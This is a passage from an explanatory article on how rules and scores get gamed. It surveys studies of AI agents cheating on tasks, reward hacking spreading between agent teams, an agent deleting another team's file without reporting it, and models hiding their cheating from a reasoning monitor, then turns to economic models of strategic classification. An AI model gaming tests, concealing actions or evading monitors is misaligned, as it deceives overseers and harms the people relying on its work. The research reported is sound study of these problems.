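When the researchers asked the model whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, it flagged only 37 percent on average. It recognised those with an obvious legal or ethical side, but missed ones that depended on procedural ambiguity or on how several rules interact. Similarly, models often refused a direct request for loopholes, but almost never refused to write a plan that would score well, even when that plan used a loophole.

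Liu, Mou and colleagues extended the training from 10 to 100 rounds on five rules to see whether patches would eventually close every loophole. The model kept finding new ones throughout, 12 to 65 per rule. In the drug-patent and credit-card cases, it kept using the old mechanism in later plans and adapted it to the wording of the patches. Many patches had restricted the visible source of the points instead of the mechanism that produced them. Similarly, if a company repaired its token leaderboard by forbidding agents to rewrite the same file all night, an employee could have an agent rewrite two files in turn.

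But the patches did have an effect. The highest scores came in the first half of the run, and in four of the five cases, no plan in the last round passed the compliance check. Whether that counts as success depends on how honest users would fare under the patched rules, which the study didn't measure. The drug-patent rule had gained 58 extra clauses by then, and a rule can stop gaming by making honest use difficult too.

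### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Liu, Mou and colleagues propose using the method to repair rules before they take effect. Drafters could train a model against a simulation of a proposed rule, then fix the loopholes it finds. In their tests, the model recovered more than half of the amendments, which had often been made only after people exploited the rule. They describe the output as hypotheses for human experts to check, not as legal advice.

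The comparison with untrained search makes this proposal more practical, because a ministry could find much of what training finds by asking an ordinary model for many plans. Sorting the plans would be harder. The 91 percent figure measures agreement with a list of known amendments, and a draft rule has no such list. Since the model flagged only 37 percent of its own loopholes, experts would have to read the plans themselves. People who want to exploit the rule can run the same search after the final text is published, when the drafters can no longer change it easily.

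The evidence has other limits. The outcomes are simulated, and the simulation reduces courts, regulators and companies to a fixed list of actions with known consequences. Human reviewers accepted the simulator's translation of plans into actions about 90 percent of the time. Liu, Mou and colleagues repeated the training with four other models, which rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent of the amendments. All were open-weight models with at most 26 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the strongest current models would do. Liu, Mou and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of damage to real institutions.

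### How often current agents cheat

A model can still exploit a flaw in a task after training, when its score on the task no longer changes it. The behavior may come from training, and an instruction to pass a test may be enough to trigger it. Studies of AI agents usually call this *cheating*, a term that covers both fooling the scorer and breaking an explicit rule.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

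| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models fell between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. The small differences at the top mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the results for each model and environment.

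How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the task and on what counts as cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that is outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an AI monitor to read the agents' reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average. More than a third of those passes involved cheating, mostly by finding the answer instead of working it out, so the pass rate without cheating was 26.1 percent. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of records for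 the same kind of task.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and build on each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one member of a team cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agent was told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. It could cheat by making the faulty test pass, or act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

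Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, while 33 percent cheated in the first round when they worked in teams, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not read it.

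After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. For OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent.

Many agents still copied a cheat after it had been rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. Many agents cheated with only one of these, either the permission in the sentence about acceptance or the method in a rejected cheat.

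Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record no longer marked any work as accepted. Over three rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while other agents cheated 2 percent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheating agents stayed at 12 percent.

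Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, agents received the same warning, but 20 percent cheated when the record didn't label the cheat and 82 percent cheated when the record labelled it as accepted. An automatic check that passes one bad solution can therefore do more damage than the solution itself.

It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if the first agent had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

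Vaid's tasks were unusual because an honest agent could never get full marks. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

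### The rule or the agent

Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, and therefore the same rule, so the difference between cheating rates of 0.8 and 62.8 percent has to come from the agents. Rates also vary among models from the same company. Google made both the model in last place and one that cheated in only 8 percent of runs, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between two versions.

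Vaid and Kouremetis instead kept the same agent and changed the instructions. One sentence about acceptance moved the same model from 6 percent to 44 percent. Kouremetis added an instruction to solve the task legitimately, then a much stricter one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, but under the strictest instructions eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The agents also changed how they cheated, searching the internet less and probing the testing system more, much as the model in Liu, Mou and colleagues' study shifted its plans to whatever the latest patch had left open.

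Vaid's system accepted any program that passed the visible tests, but the designer wanted correct programs. This gap is in the rule, so it exists whichever agent does the work, but how often it leads to gaming depends on the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. It had the same opportunity to cheat as the other agents, and Vaid doubts that it was simply unable to, because it identified the fault.

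A designer who knows which agent will do the work can rely on its honesty, as a school can rely on teachers who would never alter a mark. But if the designer publishes a rule for everybody, the least scrupulous agents will use any gap that remains, and in a competition for limited places they will rank higher as a result.

An agent's honesty is also hard to verify, because it is measured by another score. A developer could train a model not to cheat on the kinds of tasks Gray Swan uses without changing its behavior elsewhere, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that penalized models during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

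### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

A coding test can also give a model a low score because the test is flawed, or a high score because the model has already seen the answers. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and AI companies then used it widely to advertise new models. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and tests that the model can't see check whether the change works.

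OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Other tests checked for features that the description omitted.

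These 82 or so problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure real progress. The engineers didn't check the other 362 problems, which may contain more flaws.

OpenAI's second reason was *contamination*, which means that a model has already seen the test material in training. The company used one AI model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions. Contamination also makes it easier to pass a defective test that requires a function name the description doesn't mention, because the model may remember the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.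 On one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a feature that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

Neither defect requires anyone to game the benchmark. A faulty test rejects good work, so it makes a capable model look worse. Contamination raises the score without a matching rise in ability, as gaming does, but it happens because developers train on useful open-source code that includes the solutions. It would be gaming if a developer added the solutions to improve its score. NIST also describes agents obtaining information during the test that they aren't supposed to have. Better tests address only the first of these problems, unpublished test questions only the second, and restricted access only the third.

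OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4 percent broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1 percent. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66 to 73 percent, so at least 8 to 14 percentage points of the best score must come from broken tasks.

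Some of those points may be harmless, if a model guessed what an unclear description meant. Others may come from memory, or from incomplete tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks. Unlike tests that are too strict, incomplete tests allow reward hacking, because an agent can pass them without doing the whole job.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit of its tasks, its checks for contamination and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the results of its audit but not the verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

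## When a better rule exists

OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified about a year and a half after releasing it. If designers can predict how participants will respond to a rule, they can sometimes publish one that still works after everyone has responded, instead of waiting for a rule to fail.

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule, and then each participant decides whether altering their data is worth the money or effort. The designer wants to sort people by their original data, and so looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors after they respond.

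### How far to raise the cut-off

Suppose passing an exam is worth b to every candidate and each false point costs c. A candidate with a true score of q who faces a cut-off of t needs t − q false points. Faking them pays as long as

c × (t − q) ≤ b, which means q ≥ t − b/c

Nobody will therefore move their score by more than b/c, the benefit divided by the manipulation cost. (The formula assumes that people who would exactly break even go ahead.)

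Suppose passing brings a candidate a benefit of 10, and each false point reduces that benefit by 2. Candidates will then add as many as 5 points to pass. With a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of at least 55 passes. If the designer raises the cut-off to 65, a candidate with a true 60 can reach it by adding 5 points and break even, but one with a true 59 would need 6, which would take away 12, more than passing is worth. The people who pass are again those with a true score of at least 60.

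Raising the cut-off from 60 to 65 changes who games the rule but doesn't stop the gaming. The fakers now have true scores between 60 and 65, instead of between 55 and 60.

Real rules often use many pieces of data, but Hardt and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is still the best rule if costs are *separable*. This roughly means that each profile has a difficulty score, and the cost of moving to a harder profile is the difference between the two scores. Candidates look for the easiest profile that the rule accepts, so anyone who can reach that profile gets in, however complex the rule is. The designer may as well accept every profile with at least that score.

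The researchers tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the length of a message but would lose revenue by removing a link or a phone number. In simulations, their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers' estimates of what these changes would cost spammers were well off.

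*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two profiles, changing at least one into the other is free. An applicant who looks like an athlete and one who looks like a musician would probably both need time and money to look like the other. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so a better rule may exist without anyone being able to find it.

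The designer also has to know the manipulation cost. This is easiest when the rule itself imposes it, as in a setting studied in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026). Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster by the quadratic rule, and the forecaster also gains 0.04 if the organiser approves a project. A forecaster who believes the project has a 0.6 chance of success and reports 0.8 loses (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, exactly what approval is worth. An organiser who wants to approve projects with a chance of at least 0.6 should therefore approve reports of at least 0.8. Forecasters who believe anything between 0.6 and 0.8 will report 0.8, so they no longer report honestly, but the organiser approves the same projects as if it could see their beliefs.

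### When gaming is cheaper for some people

Now suppose half of the exam candidates still pay 2 per false point, but the other half pay only 1, perhaps because they have access to coaching in exam tricks. The second half can afford 10 false points.

| Cut-off | Lowest true score that passes, at 2 per point | Lowest true score that passes, at 1 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 65 | 60 | 55 |
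| 67 | 62 | 57 |
| 70 | 65 | 60 |

At a cut-off of 65, people with a true score of 55 pass alongside people with a true score of 60. Both groups show a score of 65, so no cut-off can separate them. Raising the cut-off to 70 correctly sorts the candidates who can game the score more easily, but the others then need a true score of 65 to pass.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that the errors always follow this pattern. Any sensible cut-off lies between the ones that would be right for each group alone, here 65 and 70. Within that range, only candidates with low costs wrongly pass, and only candidates with high costs wrongly fail. If the groups have equal numbers of candidates at every true score, the total number of errors is the same anywhere in the range, so the designer's choice affects only who benefits and who loses. Separate cut-offs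 would solve the problem, but designers often can't tell which group a candidate belongs to or aren't allowed to use that information.

If everyone paid 1 per point, candidates would fake up to 10 points, and a cut-off of 70 would sort them perfectly. Even cheap gaming does not harm the sorting if it costs everyone the same. Unequal costs do more damage than gaming itself. Unequal stakes have the same effect, because a candidate who pays 2 per point but values a pass at 20 will also fake up to 10 points.

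Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with the higher costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the designer never wants to fail a qualified candidate and so sets the cut-off at 65. A subsidy then lowers the higher cost from 2 to 1.25 per point, which lets members of that group raise their scores by up to 8 points. The designer can now raise the cut-off to 68 without failing anyone qualified, and fewer unqualified people from the other group get in.

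But only the designer gains from the subsidy. Nobody in the group that receives it is better off. A candidate with a true score of 60 used to pay 10 for 5 points and now pays 10 for 8. One with a true 64 used to pay 2 and now pays 5, and one with a true 66 used to pay nothing and now pays 2.50. In the other group, some people who used to pass now fail, and many of those who still pass have to fake more.

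### What qualified candidates pay

Even with equal costs, a higher cut-off protects the designer but leaves candidates worse off. A qualified candidate spends nothing to pass when the cut-off is 60. If it rises to 65, a candidate whose true score is 62 has to spend 6 to pass, and one whose true score is 60 has to spend 10, the whole value of passing.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that whenever a designer gets more accurate results by anticipating gaming, the social burden also rises. The proof requires that looking more qualified always costs more and that looking less qualified is free.

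The model assumes that everyone games the rule when they benefit from it. If the designer raises the cut-off from 60 to 65 to keep out undeserving candidates who fake their scores, a candidate with a true score of 62 who refuses to fake will fail despite deserving to pass. In the model, this candidate has an infinite manipulation cost, so differences in honesty are another source of unequal costs.

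The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. If gaining a false point takes one group twice as much effort or money and the groups are otherwise identical, that group's burden is twice as large, and the difference grows as the cut-off rises. The burden can also be unequal because the groups' original scores differ. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In a simulation where raising a score by a point was equally hard for everyone, a higher cut-off therefore increased the burden more for creditworthy black borrowers than for creditworthy white borrowers.

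Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against this burden, which often means a cut-off between the two extremes, such as 62 or 63 in the exam example. They mention aid after a natural disaster, where people in real need may find it very hard to change how they look in the data, but false claims use up money that others need.

The sorting an evaluator intended may also not be worth restoring. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, point out that an evaluator can have aims that society doesn't share. Some American law schools offer golf lessons, often aimed at women, because knowing the game helps people fit in at elite firms. If a firm values golf as a sign of a privileged background, a student who learns it to get hired is gaming the firm's rule. But the firm is selecting for the wrong thing if society wants it to hire competent lawyers whatever their background.

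### Giving less weight to evidence that people can manipulate

Instead of using a cut-off, a designer can let the outcome rise gradually with the score, and can then choose how steeply. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how steep the rise should be. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by relevance. It sees only a score, and sets

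outcome = weight × score + constant

score = relevance + weight × gaming ability

The weight appears in the second line because site owners have more reason to inflate a score that counts for more. Some owners are better at gaming the score than others. The search engine's operator wants the outcome to match relevance as closely as possible.

Suppose relevance and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. In data collected before anyone games, the score equals relevance, so a naive designer chooses a weight of 1. Sites then inflate their scores, which makes the scores less informative. If the designer keeps re-estimating the best weight from new data, it can settle at 0.68, the weight that predicts best in the data it produces. But a weight of 0.59 gives an even lower average squared error, calculated from the paper's formula.

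| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The naive weight is no better than ignoring the score. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 weakens the incentive to game, which makes the score more informative and reduces the lowest error achievable with it from 0.32 to 0.26. A weight of 0.59 is not the best use of that more informative score, which adds 0.03 and brings the total error to 0.29.

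The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59, however. Once sites have adjusted to it, the new data would justify a weight of 0.74, but switching would set off more gaming. In a competitive market, keeping the lower weight may be impossible. A bank that deliberately made less use of credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve the result.

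Here too, the damage comes from differences in how well sites can game the rule. If all sites were equally good at it, every score would rise by the same amount, and the designer could subtract that amount without losing information.

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules of this linear form and count only the accuracy of the outcome, not what the sites spend. Their conclusion can also reverse if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself. For example, an employer might value the skill of preparing well for a test.

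The economist Ian Ball extended the analysis in 2020 to scores that combine several measures, each of which some people can game more easily than others. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball found that under certain conditions the designer should give every measure less than its re-estimated weight. Milli and colleagues likewise expect a good rule for ranking pages on a social network to give little weight to the number of likes, even if likes predicted quality well before anyone gamed them.

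### Unread books and the need to know causes

These models treat every change in the score as gaming. A designer who wants to encourage improvement has to distinguish it from gaming, and often can't do so from the score alone.

Hardt and colleagues mention a finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents might fill the attic with unread books. Whether buying books is gaming depends on why the correlation exists. If children learn by reading whatever is on the shelf, buying books improves a child's chances of doing well. If educated parents own many books and also help with homework, the books may have no effect. Both explanations fit the correlation, so a school can't tell which is right if it knows only how many books each family owns and how well its children do.

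John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that this difficulty is general. Finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what, because a designer with a reliable method for finding such rules could use it to discover which features affect the target. More data of the same kind may not help, but the school could learn more by giving books to randomly chosen families and following their children's results.

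### From gaming to improvement

When people can raise their scores only by really improving, a slightly strict cut-off may correct the designer's mistakes. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, give the example of a hiring test. Suppose applicants need a true score of 60 to do the job and can raise their skill by up to 5 points. The employer doesn't know this and estimates the right cut-off at 63 from a sample of past employees. Applicants between 60 and 63 improve a little and pass. Those between 58 and 60 can also reach 63, and can then do the job. The employer makes no hiring errors, even though its estimate was wrong. A cut-off of 58 would be worse, because applicants could improve to 58, pass and still be unable to do the job.

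Attias and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious about whom they accept when applicants can improve. But they assume that nobody fakes, and they don't count qualified applicants' effort as a drawback.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model people who can either improve or fake. Improvement costs more but usually raises the score further. For example, suppose passing is worth 10, faking adds 5 points at a cost of 4, and studying adds 12 real points at a cost of 7. The table shows what people do at two cut-offs.

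| True score | Cut-off of 60 | Cut-off of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | Study | Do nothing |
| 53 to 54 | Study | Study |
| 55 to 59 | Fake | Study |
| 60 to 64 | Pass without effort | Fake |
| 65 or more | Pass without effort | Pass without effort |

Raising the cut-off makes faking useless for the people between 55 and 59, so they study instead. If they outnumber the people between 48 and 52, who give up, total studying rises. Qualified people between 60 and 64 now have to fake.

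In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the effects of faking and studying are partly random, but the pattern is the same. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. As a result, unqualified people fake less, qualified people fake more, and both groups improve more. The proof relies on several restrictions on how scores and the effects of effort are distributed. It also requires that improving not be too hard, since otherwise nobody improves at either cut-off.

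They also find that when a firm tries to be fair by lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group, so that the same share of both groups passes, it can reduce that group's incentive to improve.

In the table, studying takes more effort in total but less per point. If faking takes less effort per point, a single test generally can't make people improve without outside help such as a subsidy, just as no grading formula could make students study when cheating and copying raised both scores faster. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) show in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that a ladder of tests can sometimes make people improve without such help. Each level has a harder test and a larger reward than the one below. A person moves up or down depending on the result, or stays put if the result is unclear. Most of what people learn carries over to the next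 test, but faked points don't, so people have to fake them again.

They prove that if the steps are small enough, people can do better in the long run by always improving than by always gaming. Small steps keep the effort for each test low, and the learning accumulates. The guarantee fails if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large. In their main simulation the effort required was similar, at 0.75 per unit for gaming and 0.80 for improvement. Skills also fade between tests, which limits the skill level people can reach on a ladder of tests.

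The proof assumes that people choose the best action for the next test only, and it compares those who never game with those who never improve. In simulations that mixed gaming and improvement, a little improvement at first made the decisions less accurate, because it brought people to more levels where they could cheat. In a separate simulation, an agent that planned ahead could still choose more improvement than gaming, especially when the steps were small.

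### When some lies are impossible

A rule can also do more if participants can't tell every lie, a condition economists call *partial verification*. For example, someone with large debts and no job usually can't pass for a wealthy person with a secure career. The theorem about voting rules assumed that voters could report any ranking of the candidates. If job applicants could claim anything without being checked, they would all make whichever claim brought the best result, and a rule couldn't tell them apart.

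Whether a rule can be gamed depends partly on the direction in which people can lie. A passenger can pretend to have arrived at a gate later than they did by waiting, but they can't pretend to have arrived earlier. An airline can therefore reliably reward people who come early. If it rewarded people for coming late, everyone could wait and collect the reward.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which the best rule relies on a lie. Suppose applicants are weak, middling or strong, and each can pass for the next type up but no higher. A school wants the middling and the strong. If it accepts everyone who appears middling, the weak get in too. If it accepts only those who appear strong, the middling applicants exaggerate and get in, while the weak can't exaggerate enough. The school gets exactly the applicants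 it wants, though the rule isn't strategy-proof and no strategy-proof rule could do the same. The cut-off of 65 in the exam example works the same way, except that the larger lie is possible but not worthwhile.

This works only because the possible lies don't chain together. If weak applicants can pass for middling ones and middling ones for strong ones, but weak applicants can't pass for strong ones, a rule that tolerates lies can do better than any honest one. If weak applicants could also pass for strong ones, tolerating lies would bring no advantage, and the designer could consider only honest rules. Zhang and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best honest rule when everyone wants the same outcomes. They also prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard when lies don't chain together, even if the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection.

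A rule that gives people no reason to lie must treat each person at least as well as anyone they could pretend to be, so each lie that becomes impossible leaves the designer with one less constraint. This is partly why the liver waiting list became harder to game once priority depended on blood tests.

### Scores that can never be hacked

A more ambitious designer might look for a score that never rewards a harmful change at all. Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 theorem says when that is possible for an AI system trained by reinforcement learning. They call a score *hackable* if the system can switch from one strategy to another in a way that raises the score and lowers the target. If the system can vary its behaviour freely, by small amounts and in any direction, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all strategies exactly as the target does and those that rate them all equally.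 (A target that rates all strategies equally is a trivial exception.)

An agent with ten hours to divide between three activities shows how strict this is.

| Activity | Target, per hour | Score, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Writing tests | 2 | 1 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 |

Even though the score puts the activities in the right order, it can rise while the target falls. If the agent spends two fewer hours writing tests, and uses one of those hours to fix bugs and the other to idle, the score rises by 3 − 2 = 1 and the target falls by 4 − 3 = 1. To prevent every such swap, the score would have to place writing tests exactly two thirds of the way from idling to fixing bugs, as the target does.

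The theorem holds for the same reason. A strategy's expected total, on either the score or the target, is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Unless the score's weights match the target's in this sense, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. A designer who could match the weights exactly would have little need for a proxy.

But a hackable score isn't necessarily bad, because the definition counts every harmful switch, even one that leaves the agent below its highest possible score. In the example, the agent gets the highest score by fixing bugs for all ten hours, which is also best for the target. The risk is that training stops after the agent makes a harmful switch but before it reaches that point.

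Limiting the available strategies makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the agent has to spend the whole day on one activity, it has only three strategies, and the score in the table is unhackable because it ranks them correctly. A cruder score that gave fixing bugs and writing tests the same mark, and idling a lower one, would also be unhackable, because no switch between activities could raise the score and lower the target. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable scores of this cruder kind can exist when the number of strategies is finite. The designer then only needs to get the order right, and may leave some ties, but the agent can no longer divide its day between bugs and tests when a project needs both.

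## Making gaming costly, visible or uncertain

Most designers cannot restrict participants to a handful of strategies, so they have to accept that people will look for ways round a rule. They can only make those ways more burdensome, easier to catch or harder to plan. Researchers have tested the first two approaches in large field experiments, but the case for the third rests more on theory.

### Paying people for how they use their phones

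Several lenders in Africa analyse how applicants use their phones to decide who gets a small loan. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, worked out its formula, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. According to the theory of strategic classification, such a lender should allow for manipulation costs. The theory doesn't explain how to find these costs, but Björkegren and colleagues measured them.

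The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many texts they sent. Because financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, they instead paid participants for using their phones like a certain kind of person, such as someone with a high income. They had already asked participants about their real income and other characteristics in a survey at enrolment.

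The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In control weeks, pay didn't depend on phone use, so the app recorded natural behaviour. In other weeks, it offered each participant a random amount for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. An extra cent per text produced about 24 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Both estimates are imprecise, but the general pattern makes sense. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

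The researchers then built two kinds of rule. The ordinary kind used the weights that best predicted the truth from natural behaviour. The other kind used the weights that would predict best after people had responded, on the assumption that

behaviour under the rule = natural behaviour + weight ÷ manipulation cost

For example, high earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule for income deducted 0.40 cents per text. Texts had an estimated cost of 0.035, so a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.40 / 0.035). The cost-based rule deducted only 0.11 cents per text, which should reduce texts by about 3 a week. It lowered the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change, only slightly.

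In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly chose which rule applied and whether participants saw its exact weights, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, a measure of the typical difference between what participants received and what they would have received if payments had been based on their true characteristics.

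| | Ordinary rule | Cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use but hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use and shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 percent. Showing them the cost-based rule instead would produce an error only 9.3 percent larger than the ordinary rule's when hidden. Among people who saw the weights, the cost-based rule was 11 percent more accurate than the ordinary rule across all characteristics, which is unlikely to be chance. For income alone, the improvement was 5 percent, which could easily be chance.

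Neither rule predicted income well, because phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to game the rule. Accounting for manipulation costs can preserve the information in a score but can't add to it.

### What the designer has to know in advance

To build a cost-based rule, the designer needs the true value of the target for a sample of people, a trial that varies the reward for each behaviour the rule might use, and an estimate of how much people differ in their ability to game. Björkegren and colleagues set part of that estimate by judgement and checked it after several weeks. The estimate matters because a model that assumed far too much variation predicted the errors less accurately than one that assumed nobody would game.

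The method also assumes that changing a behaviour twice as much costs four times as much. The data roughly fitted this, although people responded less to deductions than to rewards.

Costs can fall as people discover new tricks. According to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the researchers tried to anticipate this by holding focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour. Every participant also heard a discussion of such methods before starting. These steps can't cover a trick nobody has thought of yet. If someone wrote a program that made calls automatically, the designer would have to measure the cost of calls again.

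A designer who can't afford an experiment could ask people to guess the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including economists and staff at the Busara Center, how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behaviour. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations reported in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a rule for income based on them achieved about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs would bring. A rule for intelligence based on the guesses made practically no difference.

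Two simpler approaches did less well in simulations. The first, dropping every behaviour that people can easily change, also throws away useful information. Average battery level, for instance, was easy to alter but among the best predictors. The second, re-estimating the ordinary rule whenever people adapt to it, came close to the cost-based rule after about four rounds but then got worse again. A designer who does this is always responding to the previous round.

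### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

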